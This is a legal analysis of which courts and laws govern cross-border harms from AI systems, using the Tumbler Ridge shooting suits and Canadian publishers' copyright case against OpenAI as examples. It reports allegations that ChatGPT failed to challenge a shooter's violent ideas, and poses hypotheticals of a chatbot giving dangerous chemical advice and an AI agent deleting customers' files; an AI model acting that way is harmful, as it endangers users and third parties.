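The largest difference between American and European civil law may be how much money courts award. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash in Florida that killed a woman and badly injured her boyfriend. The car was on Autopilot, and its driver was reaching for his phone. The jury found Tesla one third responsible, which made its share of the compensation about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. American prosecutors have been much less willing to blame Tesla for such crashes.

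Few awards are that large, and judges often reduce them. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and many states set lower limits.

German courts don't award punitive damages, and English courts award them only in narrow circumstances, such as when a defendant calculated that breaking the law would be profitable. Judges decide nearly all these cases without a jury. An English widow receives a fixed sum of about £15,000 for bereavement, and German courts typically award close relatives around €10,000 for grief. Both countries also compensate families for lost financial support, which can be worth far more if the person who died had a high income.

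American lawyers often work for a *contingency fee*, usually about a third of what the client wins and nothing if the client loses. Each side normally pays its own lawyers, so a victim who loses doesn't have to pay the company's legal bill. German lawyers can charge such fees only in limited circumstances, and the loser pays both sides' costs up to fixed amounts. England also has no-win, no-fee arrangements, and people who lose injury claims there usually don't have to pay the other side's costs. But a smaller expected award makes it harder to pay for the experts needed to examine a complex AI model. If the patient was retired and nobody depended on his income, the widow's claim in England might be worth less than the experts' fees, so she would have good reason to try California first.

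## Which court hears a claim that crosses a border?

A court can hear a claim against a foreign AI company only if it has power over that company, which lawyers call *personal jurisdiction*. Courts in the company's home state nearly always have it. Courts in other states may have it if the company deliberately sold its service to people there, or if the harm happened there. Several courts may therefore be able to hear the same claim. Some award far more money than others, so the two sides can spend months arguing over which court should hear the case before anyone considers who was at fault.

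OpenAI is now trying to move lawsuits over a mass shooting in British Columbia from California to Canada. In an earlier case, it tried to move Canadian publishers' claims from Ontario to the United States.

### When a court has power over a foreign company

In the United States, the Constitution limits the power of each state's courts. Anyone can sue a company in the state where it has its headquarters, so California's courts have power over OpenAI. Elsewhere, the company must have deliberately dealt with people in the state, and the claim must relate to those dealings. In 2011 the Supreme Court threw out a New Jersey worker's suit against the English maker of a machine that had cut off four of his fingers. The company had sold its machines through an American distributor and hadn't specifically targeted New Jersey. Online companies may find it harder to argue that they didn't target a state.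 In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), a federal appeals court let a Californian sue a Canadian payments company in California for allegedly collecting his data, although the company treated Californians like everyone else. A French or Chinese developer that sells chatbot subscriptions in California could expect similar treatment. But a developer that only publishes a model for anyone to download would have a better chance of avoiding American courts.

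Canadian courts look for a *real and substantial connection* between the dispute and the province. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, explains that a claimant must first show a recognised link, such as that the defendant lives or carries on business in the province or committed the wrong there. The defendant can then try to show that the link is too weak. A company can commit a wrong in a province without having an office there. In the 1970s the Supreme Court of Canada let an electrician's family sue in Saskatchewan, where a light bulb had electrocuted him, although the manufacturer had made it elsewhere. But an injured person's living in the province isn't enough. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Judgment on appeal* (2025), Ontario's courts had no power over the foreign companies that a Canadian traveller sued after being hurt abroad. The Court has also agreed to consider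 an alleged price-fixing conspiracy among Japanese companies that had effects in Canada, according to *Supreme Court of Canada to Hear Jurisdiction Appeal*.

The EU has common rules for defendants based in a member state, but mostly leaves claims against defendants based elsewhere to national law. German courts accept claims over a wrongful act if either the act or the injury happened in Germany. French law lets French citizens and residents sue foreigners in France over almost anything. EU law lets consumers sue at home over a contract with a foreign company that directs its business at their country. Many American AI companies have a subsidiary in Ireland that victims can sue under the common rules, though the subsidiary may have had nothing to do with building the model.

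Companies often try to decide in advance where disputes will be heard through their terms of use. OpenAI's terms send many disputes with American users to private arbitration. These terms don't normally bind a stranger a user attacks, because that person never agreed to them.

### When a court can send a claim elsewhere

Even a court with power over a company can sometimes decline the case. Under *forum non conveniens*, a common-law doctrine whose Latin name means "unsuitable forum", a judge can stop a claim because another country's court is clearly more suitable. An American judge first checks that the other court is available and can offer a real remedy. The judge then weighs practical and public considerations that the Supreme Court listed in 1947:

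- *Practical considerations* include where the documents and witnesses are, what it would cost to bring them to court, and whether the court can force unwilling witnesses to testify.
- *Public considerations* include how busy the court is, which community has the greater interest in the dispute, and how much foreign law the judge would have to apply.

The leading American case is *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981). A small plane made in Pennsylvania crashed in Scotland, killing six Scottish people. The representative of five of their estates sued in the United States and admitted she did so because American law was more generous. The Supreme Court held that the judge could send the case to Scotland. It said that the foreign law being less generous should normally carry little weight, unless the remedy there was so poor that it was "no remedy at all". It also gave less weight to a foreign claimant's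 choice of an American court than to an American's.

Canadian courts have a similar doctrine and also sometimes refuse to hear claims against local companies. Ontario's appeal court upheld a refusal to hear claims against Barrick Gold, a mining company based in Toronto, over alleged torture and other abuses at a Tanzanian mine owned by a Barrick subsidiary (Polyzogopoulos, 2026, *Court of Appeal Summaries*). Key witnesses were in Tanzania, and an Ontario court couldn't compel them to testify.

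EU courts have much less freedom to do this. In 2005 the EU's Court of Justice held that an English court, then subject to EU law, couldn't send a claim against an Englishman to Jamaica, even though the accident happened on a beach there. An Irish court therefore couldn't refuse a claim against an AI company's Irish subsidiary just because a Californian court seemed more convenient. A later reform lets EU courts defer to a court outside the EU in some cases where proceedings have already started there.

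### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. She injured around two dozen other people.

According to one of the complaints, OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier for "gun violence activity and planning" (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The company closed the account but didn't tell the police. She opened another, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. The claimants allege that staff who reviewed the first account wanted to alert the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). OpenAI says it concluded the threat didn't meet its standard for contacting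 the police. Sam Altman has since apologised for not alerting the police.

The first lawsuit began in Vancouver in March. Western Standard names the claimants as Cia Edmonds and her daughters Maya and Dahlia Gebala. Maya, who is 12, had been shot three times and has a severe brain injury. The family soon withdrew the case. In April their Canadian lawyers joined Edelson, an American firm known for suing technology companies, and filed seven suits in San Francisco's federal court for the Gebalas and other families. NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) describes claims that OpenAI was negligent and that ChatGPT was a defective product because it didn't challenge the shooter's violent ideas.

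On 2 September, students, teachers and others who had been at the school filed thirty more suits in California. They alleged that OpenAI's public relations side had overruled its safety team, which OpenAI denies. British Columbia's government also sued there later that month. When announcing the suit, the province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). By mid-November there were 41 suits.

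The families' lawyers openly prefer California because it offers higher damages. In Mach (2026), *Broader remedies, no caps on damages*, John Rice says that the damages available in British Columbia are "massively dwarfed" by those in California. British Columbia's wrongful-death law mainly replaces money that the dead person would have provided. Parents who lose a child may therefore receive very little, because few children support their parents. Canadian courts also cap compensation for an injured person's pain and suffering at somewhat under C$500,000 in today's money. But suing in California doesn't guarantee Californian damages, since the judge could still apply British Columbia's law.

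### Should California keep the cases?

OpenAI asked the Californian court in September to dismiss the suits in favour of British Columbia's courts. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) summarises OpenAI's argument that the victims, police officers, mental-health providers and school officials are in British Columbia, where a Californian court can't force them to give evidence. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company also said the cases involved the province's policies on matters such as policing and firearms. OpenAI argued that the province's interest outweighed California's more general interest in regulating local companies.

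The individual claimants replied on 5 November that nearly everyone who reviewed the shooter's account worked in California, and that some families might recover little more than funeral costs in British Columbia (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

Both sides are probably right about where their evidence is. To prove that OpenAI was careless, the families need to know who read the flagged conversations, what they recommended and why the company didn't call the police. Most of that evidence is in San Francisco. But the families must also prove that a call would have prevented the shooting, which depends partly on what the RCMP would have done if warned.

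*Piper* helps OpenAI because the claimants are foreign, the deaths happened abroad, and the Supreme Court gave little weight to the prospect of lower damages. The Gebalas' first lawsuit also makes it harder to argue that British Columbia's courts are unsuitable. But the appeals court that covers California treats dismissal on this ground as exceptional.

The province's lawsuit weakens OpenAI's best public-interest argument. OpenAI says British Columbia should decide these questions for itself, but the province's government has asked a Californian judge to decide them. The province also wants damages, so its choice of court isn't neutral. Still, by suing in California, it has made it easier for the court there to order the province to produce records. The RCMP is a federal force, so OpenAI might have trouble getting police evidence.

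As of 5 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley appears not to have ruled on where the cases belong. On 3 December she rejected OpenAI's request to keep all the shooter's chat logs secret, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law and the RCMP's investigation, but she noted that neither the province nor the RCMP had asked for secrecy. She ordered the logs released on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. She may be similarly sceptical when OpenAI relies on other Canadian interests that Canadian authorities haven't raised, but the order doesn't show how she will rule on where the cases belong.

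OpenAI has also asked her to dismiss the suits on other grounds. In a motion filed on 18 November, it denied any duty to warn the police and raised the constitutional free-speech defence it is also using in the Florida State University litigation. It would lose that defence in a Canadian court, so moving the cases would disadvantage OpenAI too.

### The Canadian publishers' case

In 2024 a group of Canadian news organisations, including the *Toronto Star*'s publisher, *The Globe and Mail* and CBC, sued OpenAI in Ontario. They say it copied their articles to train its models, and that this infringed copyright, broke their websites' terms and unjustly enriched the company. OpenAI replied that it wasn't based in Ontario and did no business there, and that it had trained its models and collected web content elsewhere, according to The Canadian Press' *News publishers’ copyright lawsuit against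 OpenAI to go ahead in Ontario* (2025). It wanted an American court to hear the case. The publishers argued that moving the case there could mean surrendering Canada's jurisdiction over much of its digital economy (Osman, *OpenAI asks court to move Canadian news publishers’ lawsuit to the U.S.*, 2025).

On 7 November 2025, the Ontario Superior Court dismissed the claims against four OpenAI companies but let those against six others proceed. It found three links with Ontario. Some of the companies did business there by offering services to local users and collecting data from Canadian websites. The publishers also had a good arguable case that copyright infringement took place in Ontario, and that OpenAI had made contracts there by accepting the websites' terms of use. The court refused to apply forum non conveniens and send the case to the United States.

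Lenczner Slaght's *Canadian Courts Have Jurisdiction to Address Misappropriation by AI Companies* (2025) calls the ruling a precedent for suing foreign technology companies in Canada over what they do online. The firm represents the publishers, so it has reason to read the ruling broadly. Sookman criticizes the court for relying on OpenAI's virtual activities without discussing later Supreme Court decisions that, in his view, require a physical presence to carry on business in a province. But Ontario's Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal on 13 November 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). OpenAI can still argue that some of the alleged copying happened outside Canada and didn't break Canadian copyright law.

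### Is OpenAI contradicting itself?

| | Publishers' case | Tumbler Ridge cases |
|---|---|---|
| Where the claimants sued | Ontario | California |
| Where OpenAI wants the case | United States | British Columbia |
| OpenAI's main argument about place | It trained its models and collected web content outside Ontario | The shooting and much of the evidence were in British Columbia |
| The claimants' main argument about place | OpenAI collected content from Canadian websites and serves Canadian users | OpenAI made the important decisions in California |
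| Position in early December 2026 | Ontario kept most of the case, and OpenAI lost its appeal | No known ruling on the forum |

OpenAI's positions are legally consistent because in Ontario it mainly denied that the court had power over it, while in California it accepts the court's power but says another court would be more suitable. The evidence also differs, since the engineers who trained the models can explain what they copied but not how Canadian police would have responded to a warning.

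The company's arguments also favour the courts where it is likely to do better. Damages for the shooting would probably be lower in British Columbia, and American copyright law has a flexible "fair use" defence that is broader than Canada's equivalent. The claimants also argue for the courts that suit them. The publishers emphasise OpenAI's business in Canada because they want a Canadian court, while the shooting victims emphasise its decisions in San Francisco because they want American damages. A judge shouldn't hold this against either side, since nobody is required to sue in the court that suits their opponent.

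### Conditions for sending a case away

American judges often make a company accept conditions before sending a case abroad, as one did when sending the Bhopal gas victims' claims to India in 1986. The company may have to promise that it will:

- accept the foreign court's power over it
- not argue that the claimants missed the foreign deadline for suing
- provide documents and make its employees available as witnesses
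- pay any final judgment.

The judge may also let the claimants return if the foreign court refuses to hear them.

The first condition would stop OpenAI from arguing in a British Columbia court, as it did in Ontario, that it does no business in the province. The third would matter more, because a Canadian judge can't directly order someone in San Francisco to testify. A promise from OpenAI might not cover former employees, so the families' lawyers would want to question them before leaving California.

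These conditions don't normally make a company pay damages as large as an American court would award. In the 1980s David Robertson, an American law professor, surveyed lawyers whose cases American courts had sent abroad, and found that fewer than one in twenty of those cases had reached trial in a foreign court. Most of the claimants had settled or given up. Suing is easier in British Columbia than in many other places, and Maya Gebala could still claim the cost of lifelong care there, since Canadian courts don't cap damages for care. Parents whose children died would have much less reason to sue again there.

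## Which country's civil law does the court apply?

If the Tumbler Ridge cases stay in California, the judge may still have to decide them partly under British Columbia's law. Each legal system has *choice-of-law rules* that determine when its courts apply foreign law. These rules differ, so moving a case to another court can change the law that governs it.

The applicable law covers only the substance of a claim. A court always follows its own rules of procedure, such as those on juries and discovery, as the Manitoba Law Reform Commission explains.

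A party that relies on foreign law has to explain what that law is. In her ruling on the shooter's chat logs, Judge Corley was not persuaded by OpenAI's "vague reference" to British Columbia's privacy law, The Canadian Press reported.

Suppose a man in Munich asks a chatbot which cleaning products he can safely mix. The answer is wrong, and the mixture gives off chlorine gas, which damages the lungs of a friend visiting from Vienna. A Californian company trained the model, and its Irish subsidiary runs the service in Europe. The friend sues the Californian company. German, Austrian or Californian law might apply, depending on which court hears the case and whether a chatbot counts as a product.

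### The EU's Rome II Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), known as Rome II, determines which country's law applies to most claims that don't arise from a contract. It binds every member state except Denmark. It is meant to ensure that courts in different member states, such as Germany and Ireland, apply the same country's law to the same claim. That can be the law of a country outside the EU. Britain kept nearly identical rules when it left the EU.

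Under article 4, the general rule is that the law of the country where the damage occurs applies. Only the direct damage counts. The gas injured the friend in Munich, so the damage occurred in Germany even if she later loses wages in Vienna. The rule has two exceptions:

- If the victim and the defendant habitually live in the same country, that country's law applies. A company normally "lives" where it has its central administration. If the friend had been visiting from San Francisco, a German court would start with Californian law.
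- If the case is "manifestly more closely connected" with another country, that country's law applies. An existing contract between the two sides could create such a connection.

Article 5 has a special sequence for damage caused by a product. The court applies the law of the first country on this list in which the product was marketed:

1. the country where the victim habitually lives
2. the country where someone acquired the product
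3. the country where the damage occurred.

Both exceptions to article 4 have equivalents here.

If the chatbot is a product and the company also sells it in Austria, Austrian law governs the friend's claim, even though she never used the chatbot herself. If the chatbot is a service, German law applies under article 4. Rome II doesn't define "product", but the new Product Liability Directive treats software as one, and a German court would probably treat the chatbot as one too.

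If the friend also sued the man who mixed the chemicals, German law would govern that claim, so one judge might apply two countries' laws to the same injury. She might prefer German law for both claims, because Austria is late in adopting the new Directive. She could argue that the case is manifestly more closely connected with Germany, where the man received the advice and she breathed the gas. But this exception is meant for unusual cases, and it isn't very unusual for a product to injure a visitor abroad.

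If the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen that its product, or one of the same type, would be marketed in the country whose law the product sequence selects, the law of the company's own country applies instead. This could protect a developer that sold its chatbot only to American hospitals if a reseller took it to Austria without the developer's knowledge, but it wouldn't help a company that accepts Austrian subscribers.

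The applicable law determines who can claim, how much they can recover and which facts the court must presume. The court therefore applies the Directive's presumptions about defects if they are part of that law, but its power to order disclosure of documents depends mostly on its own country's procedural rules.

Article 17 requires the court to take account of the safety rules in force where and when the defendant acted, "as a matter of fact" and where appropriate. Suppose a developer followed all the safety rules in California, which let it release a model after one kind of test, while Austrian law expected two. The court could treat this compliance as evidence that the developer had been careful, but Austrian law would still decide whether it was liable.

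An EU court can refuse to apply a foreign rule that is manifestly incompatible with its own country's public policy. Rome II mentions excessive punitive damages as a possible example. If a German court had to apply Californian law to the visitor from San Francisco, it could therefore refuse to award very large punitive damages.

Rome II excludes claims over privacy and defamation, so each country uses its own rules for them. If a chatbot falsely calls a Viennese doctor a criminal, a German court starts with the law of the place where the defendant acted, but lets the doctor choose the law of the place where the harm occurred. English courts generally allow a claim for defamation abroad only if it would succeed under both English law and the foreign law.

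### The American tests

Each American state has its own choice-of-law rules, and a federal court hearing a claim under state law uses those of the state where it sits. About half the states follow the *Second Restatement of Conflict of Laws*, which the American Law Institute published in 1971. The court looks for the state or country with the "most significant relationship" to each disputed issue. It considers:

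- where the injury happened
- where the conduct that caused it happened
- where the two sides live or do business
- where any relationship between them was centred.

Judges weigh these connections along with the purposes of the competing laws and what people could reasonably have expected. In an injury case, they apply the law of the place of injury unless another place has a more significant relationship to the issue.

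For the chlorine accident, a judge using this test would start with German law. The friend could argue that Californian law should decide whether to punish the company, since its employees trained and tested the model there. The judge could accept this and still use German law to calculate her compensation. Lawyers call splitting a case this way *dépeçage*.

California compares governments' interests instead, in three steps:

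1. The judge asks whether the laws really differ on the issue in dispute. If they don't, Californian law applies.
2. If they differ, the judge asks whether each government has an interest in having its own law applied to these facts. If only one does, its law applies.
3. If both do, the judge applies the law of the government whose interest would suffer more if its law were set aside.

In *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974), the family of a man from Mexico who died in a car accident in California sued the Californian driver. Mexican law would have limited their damages to about $2,000. The California Supreme Court applied Californian law because the Mexican limit was meant to protect defendants from Mexico, and this defendant was Californian. Mexico therefore had no interest in limiting what its own citizens could recover from a Californian.

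The court was more cautious in *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010). A man breathed asbestos at an Oklahoma refinery in 1957, moved to California and later developed cancer. Oklahoma law barred his claim because too much time had passed since the boiler there was installed. The court applied Oklahoma's law, although the defendant was from New York. It reasoned that a state has an interest in limiting the liability of outside businesses that operate there, and usually has the strongest interest in conduct within its borders.

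The friend from Vienna would rely on *Hurtado*. Germany and Austria don't award punitive damages, but neither has much reason to protect a Californian company from them. The company would cite *McCann* and argue that Germany can also decide how much liability companies face for selling chatbots to Germans. The friend has a good reply on punitive damages if the company made its careless decisions in California. Her case for compensation under Californian law is weaker than the Hurtado family's, because she was hurt in Munich.

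She might also want German or Austrian rules on defective software and Californian rules on damages. A judge who chooses the applicable law issue by issue can allow this, but should be wary of a combination more generous than lawmakers in any of these places intended.

### The Canadian rule

Canadian courts apply the law of the place where the wrong occurred. The Supreme Court of Canada adopted this rule in *Tolofson v. Jensen* (1994). A 12-year-old from British Columbia was injured in Saskatchewan in a car that his father was driving, and he sued in British Columbia. British Columbia law would have allowed the claim, but Saskatchewan's deadline for suing had passed. The Court applied Saskatchewan law. McEvoy recalls in *Choice of Law in Torts* that many lawyers were surprised the Court didn't adopt the American approach.

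The Court wanted a rule that was certain and easy to apply. It let judges use their own law in international cases where the foreign law would cause injustice, but expected them to need this discretion rarely. The Court of Appeal for Ontario's *Wong v. Lee* (2002) concerned an accident in New York State in which the driver, the passenger and the car's owner all came from Ontario. The majority, by two votes to one, still applied New York law. It held that an injustice had to be "beyond ordinary differences" between the two laws. An earlier Ontario case had met that standard because the foreign law gave the victim's relatives no claim.

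A Canadian court would probably have no power over the chlorine case, but if it did, it would most likely apply German law. The company may have been careless in California, but Canadian courts usually treat a wrong as occurring where the victim was hurt. Canadian law has no separate sequence of rules for product claims, so the friend's home in Vienna wouldn't matter.

Walsh defends this focus on place in *Territoriality and Choice of Law in the Supreme Court of Canada* against critics who think it revives discredited ideas. Focusing on place makes the chlorine case much simpler than the European or Californian test does, but it also means a victim's rights can depend on which side of a border an accident happened.

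### What the Tumbler Ridge claims are worth

The choice between Californian and British Columbian law could matter more to the Tumbler Ridge families than proving that OpenAI was careless.

| Issue | British Columbia | California |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to warn about a user's violence | Unsettled for AI companies | Unsettled for AI companies; limited duty for therapists |
| Pain and suffering of a survivor | At most about C$475,000 | No cap outside medical malpractice |
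| Parents' loss of a child's companionship | Little or nothing | Compensation without a cap outside medical malpractice |
| Punitive damages | Rare and usually modest | Potentially very large, if there was malice, oppression or fraud |

In 1978, the Supreme Court of Canada capped compensation for pain and suffering at C$100,000 in three cases about catastrophic injuries. Mach reports that inflation had raised the cap to roughly C$475,000 by July 2026. If forty people each received the maximum, they would get about C$19 million in total. The families' American lawyer expects to seek more than US$1 billion, according to battlefordsNOW's *Tumbler Ridge families likely to seek US$1 billion in lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Lost earnings and the cost of care would add to the Canadian total but still leave it far below US$1 billion.

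The families' Canadian lawyers are right that a single Canadian victim can't expect anything like an American award. They told CP24 (2026) that the largest punitive award in Canadian history was C$1.5 million. That figure is too low if it includes class actions, since a Quebec judge ordered tobacco companies in 2015 to pay C$131 million in punitive damages to a class of almost a million smokers.

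Californian law also limits punitive damages when the victim has died. Families suing over their own loss can't recover them. The victim's estate can, but generally only if the victim survived the injury for at least a short time.

### The duty to warn

In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told a university therapist that he planned to kill a woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect someone a patient seriously threatens. Most American states now recognise some version of this duty, according to Fortune (2026).

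Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the Tumbler Ridge school, argues that OpenAI had a similar duty because some users treated ChatGPT as a therapist. According to McIntyre, OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under Californian law. A statute has also narrowed the therapist's duty to serious threats against a "reasonably identifiable" victim. If the shooter described gun violence without naming a target, even a human therapist might not have been liable.

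But OpenAI's reply also rules out two limits on its liability. The statute protects licensed therapists from wider liability, and a company that isn't a therapist can't claim that protection or rely on California's malpractice cap. The families can also avoid *Tarasoff* by arguing that ChatGPT made the attack more likely. They would then be suing OpenAI for what its product did, as well as for staying silent.

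British Columbia's law isn't clearly less favourable. *Danger Was Flagged, but Not Reported* says provinces across Canada have adopted the *Tarasoff* principle, which is probably too strong. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a British Columbia case, the Supreme Court of Canada let a psychiatrist disclose a man's plan to murder sex workers in Vancouver. The decision concerned confidentiality and didn't make anyone pay damages for keeping quiet.

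Bars may be a better Canadian comparison for the families. Canadian courts have held that a bar that serves a customer too much alcohol can owe a duty to people he might hit on the road. Like a bar, OpenAI profits from its users, and it had noticed that this user might be dangerous. OpenAI would answer that a drunk driver is a much more predictable danger than someone who writes about violence.

### Which law would each court choose?

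A British Columbia court would almost certainly apply British Columbia's law, because the shooting happened there. The families could argue that the wrong occurred in San Francisco, where OpenAI decided not to call the police. Even if the court agreed, the cap might still apply. In *Somers v. Fournier* (2002), which concerned a car accident in New York State, Ontario's appeal court treated the cap as procedural, so an Ontario judge had to apply it whichever law governed the claim.

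That decision could help the families in California. If the cap is only a rule of Canadian procedure, they can argue that an American court should ignore it even if it applies British Columbia's law. A Californian judge doesn't have to classify the cap as Canadian judges do, but it would be awkward for OpenAI to argue that the cap should carry more weight in California than it does in Canada.

OpenAI has described the cases as raising "significant issues of British Columbia law", Weichel reports. If the cases stay in California, Judge Corley will have to test that description separately for each issue.

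The two laws may not conflict on the duty to warn, because it is not yet clear that they differ. If they don't conflict, the judge would apply Californian law.

On compensation, the families can use *Hurtado* to argue that British Columbia's limits mainly protect defendants and insurers in the province, and that OpenAI is neither. OpenAI can use *McCann* to argue that the province also has an interest in limiting the risks of foreign companies that serve its residents. It can add that two people with the same injury shouldn't receive vastly different sums because one was hurt by a Californian company and the other by a local one. The families seem to have the better argument, because the alleged carelessness took place in California and the province is suing there too. But the province's legislature hasn't repealed the limits, and the government doesn't change them by suing in California.

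The families' case for Californian law is strongest on punitive damages, because these are meant to punish and deter, and California has an obvious interest in how executives in San Francisco respond to warnings. The families would still need clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud by someone senior. If they can prove their allegation that OpenAI's public relations side overruled its safety team, it would matter a great deal here.

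### Can terms of use choose the law?

AI companies can put a *choice-of-law clause* in their terms of use, typically choosing the law of their home state. American courts usually enforce such a clause if the chosen state has a reasonable connection with the contract and that state's law doesn't violate an important policy of a state with a greater interest in the dispute. Whether the clause covers injury claims as well as contract disputes depends mostly on its wording.

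A choice-of-law clause applies only if the user agreed to the terms that contain it. In August 2026, a federal judge in California refused to send a privacy suit against Elon Musk's company xAI to Texas, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. The terms of xAI's chatbot, Grok, required users to sue in Texas, but the sign-up and chat screens didn't make those terms conspicuous enough. This clause was about which court hears a case, but a choice-of-law clause in the same terms would have the same problem.

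EU consumers have more protection. Under Rome II, once the harm has happened, the parties can agree which law governs an injury claim. They can agree beforehand only if they are all acting commercially and freely negotiate the agreement. A clause that a consumer accepts when opening an account therefore doesn't determine which law governs a later injury claim.

A separate regulation, Rome I, governs contracts. It lets a company choose the law of a consumer contract, but if the company directs its business at the consumer's country, the consumer keeps any protections under that country's law that a contract can't remove. In a 2016 case about Amazon's choice of Luxembourg law for its Austrian customers, the EU's Court of Justice held that such a clause is unfair if it misleads consumers into thinking that only Luxembourg law applies. These limits exist because consumers can't bargain over standard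 terms and rarely read them.

Like clauses about where to sue, choice-of-law clauses don't bind people who never agreed to them, such as the friend from Vienna or the children in Tumbler Ridge. Under Rome II, a choice of law can't harm the rights of third parties. The clauses are more useful between companies. A developer and a clinic can agree that Californian law decides which of them ultimately pays for a patient's death, but the patient's widow isn't bound by that agreement when she sues either one.

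### When the damage has no clear place

Rome II and the Canadian rule both work best when an injury happens in one identifiable place. But an AI agent might delete customers' files in twenty countries within an hour. Under Rome II, a court would normally apply each country's law to the damage there, which lawyers call the *mosaic* approach, so one software error could require evidence about twenty legal systems. Many of the individual losses would be too small to justify the cost, although the total could be very large.

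Sometimes nobody can say where the damage happened. A cloud provider may split a German company's files between data centres in Ireland and Finland and move them without telling anyone. If an AI agent destroys the files, applying the law of the country where the servers stood at that moment would make the result depend on chance. The law of the country where the company has its headquarters seems more sensible, since that is where people can no longer do their work. A European judge might apply that law under the exception for cases with a manifestly closer connection to another country.

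Lost money is similarly hard to locate. If an AI adviser loses the savings of a woman in Munich, the loss might have occurred at her home, at her bank in Luxembourg or on an exchange in New York. In a 2016 case about jurisdiction, the EU's Court of Justice held that the location of a bank account wasn't enough by itself to show where a loss occurred. Judges often consult such cases when applying Rome II, but the cases don't always lead to a single country.

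Canada has the same difficulty with defamation, because people can read a false statement anywhere. According to Mondaq, the defendants in a 2012 case over a book about a gold-mining company's activities in Africa asked the Supreme Court of Canada to apply the law of the place of "most substantial publication". The Court left the question open. That test would be hard to apply to a chatbot, which may produce the same false statement in different words for a few people in each of several countries, so that there is no main place of publication.

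## When do a state's criminal law and AI rules reach a model built abroad?

Criminal courts, unlike civil courts, apply only their own state's law. When a model built in one country causes a death in another, prosecutors must therefore show that their own law covers what the developer did. Prosecutors in several countries may be able to do so for the same death.

Each state decides how far its criminal law extends. According to a law course from UNJF, a French online teaching service, the one firm prohibition in international law is on enforcing that law in another state's territory. Three links between a crime and a state matter most for AI:

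- *Territory*: someone committed the crime, or part of it, in the state. Many states count a crime as committed there if only its result, such as a death, happened there.
- *Nationality of the accused*: one of the state's citizens or companies committed the crime abroad.
- *Nationality of the victim*: a crime abroad harmed one of the state's citizens.

These links often point to different countries. Schultz (2025), in *Personhood, Crimes and Criminal Liability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines an American in Romania who hacks a computer in Bulgaria and uses it to extort money from an Italian on holiday in Malta. The ordinary rules already place this crime in more than one country, though Schultz asks where it happened and suggests treating cyberspace partly like the high seas. Romania could prosecute because the hacker acted there, Bulgaria because the computer was there, and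 Malta because the victim was there. Italy might also be able to prosecute based on the victim's nationality.

### The *Lotus* case

The leading case on overlapping jurisdiction concerned a careless killing. On 2 August 1926 the French steamship *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, sinking it and killing eight Turkish people. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkish police arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch. A court there sentenced him to 80 days in prison and a fine for manslaughter, although nobody accused him of intending harm. France argued that only French courts could try him, because he had been on a French ship.

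The two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, which ruled for Turkey in 1927. The judges split evenly, so the president's casting vote decided the case. The Court treated the Turkish ship like Turkish territory. It found no rule that stopped Turkey from prosecuting a crime whose effects occurred there, although France could have prosecuted Demons too.

France also argued that manslaughter can't be located where the victim dies, because the offender doesn't aim at that place. The Court left this question to Turkish law, but observed that states punish manslaughter "in consideration of their effects rather than of the subjective intention" of the offender. The victim's country can easily claim jurisdiction over crimes of negligence because the law usually punishes carelessness only when it hurts someone, which makes the injury or death part of the crime.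 For example, nobody can be guilty of negligent homicide until someone dies, whereas a person can be guilty of attempted murder as soon as he posts a bomb.

Judge Loder, who dissented, accepted that a man who shoots someone across a border commits a crime on the other side, because he means to hurt someone there. Loder thought it was a fiction to say the same of a navigator trying to avoid an accident. AI developers could make his argument, since they rarely want to hurt anyone and may not know where their users are.

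Later treaties reversed the result for ships. Only the accused's home country or the country whose flag the accused's ship flies can now prosecute someone for a collision on the high seas (Serdy, 2026). But these treaties don't cover other careless killings. In 2020 an arbitral tribunal used similar reasoning about two Indian fishermen whom Italian marines had shot from a merchant ship. It found that India and Italy both had jurisdiction, although the marines had immunity as Italian officials. Lawyers now generally expect a state to show a recognised link to the crime, and a death on its territory is one of the strongest links.

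### How far national criminal laws extend

Under section 9 of the German Criminal Code, an offence is committed wherever the offender acted and, if the offence requires a result, wherever that result occurred. Negligent homicide requires a death, so if a patient in Munich dies because of a chatbot's answer, German law applies even if the company made every careless decision in California. The Swiss Criminal Code (1937) has a similar rule.

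German prosecutors don't have to show that the conduct was also a crime in California, so a clerical error in San Francisco could be a crime in Germany even though Californian law wouldn't punish it. The Model Penal Code would avoid this by barring a state from convicting someone of causing a death there through conduct elsewhere if that conduct would have been lawful had the death happened where he acted. The bar doesn't apply if he caused the death purposely or knowingly.

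Offences that don't require a result are harder to connect to Germany. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice held that a man who had uploaded Nazi symbols to YouTube from the Czech Republic hadn't committed an offence in Germany. Parliament later extended the law to cover Germans, and people based in Germany, who spread such symbols in the country from abroad. A law against releasing an untested AI model could likewise fail to cover releases from abroad if the offence didn't depend on the model hurting or endangering anyone.

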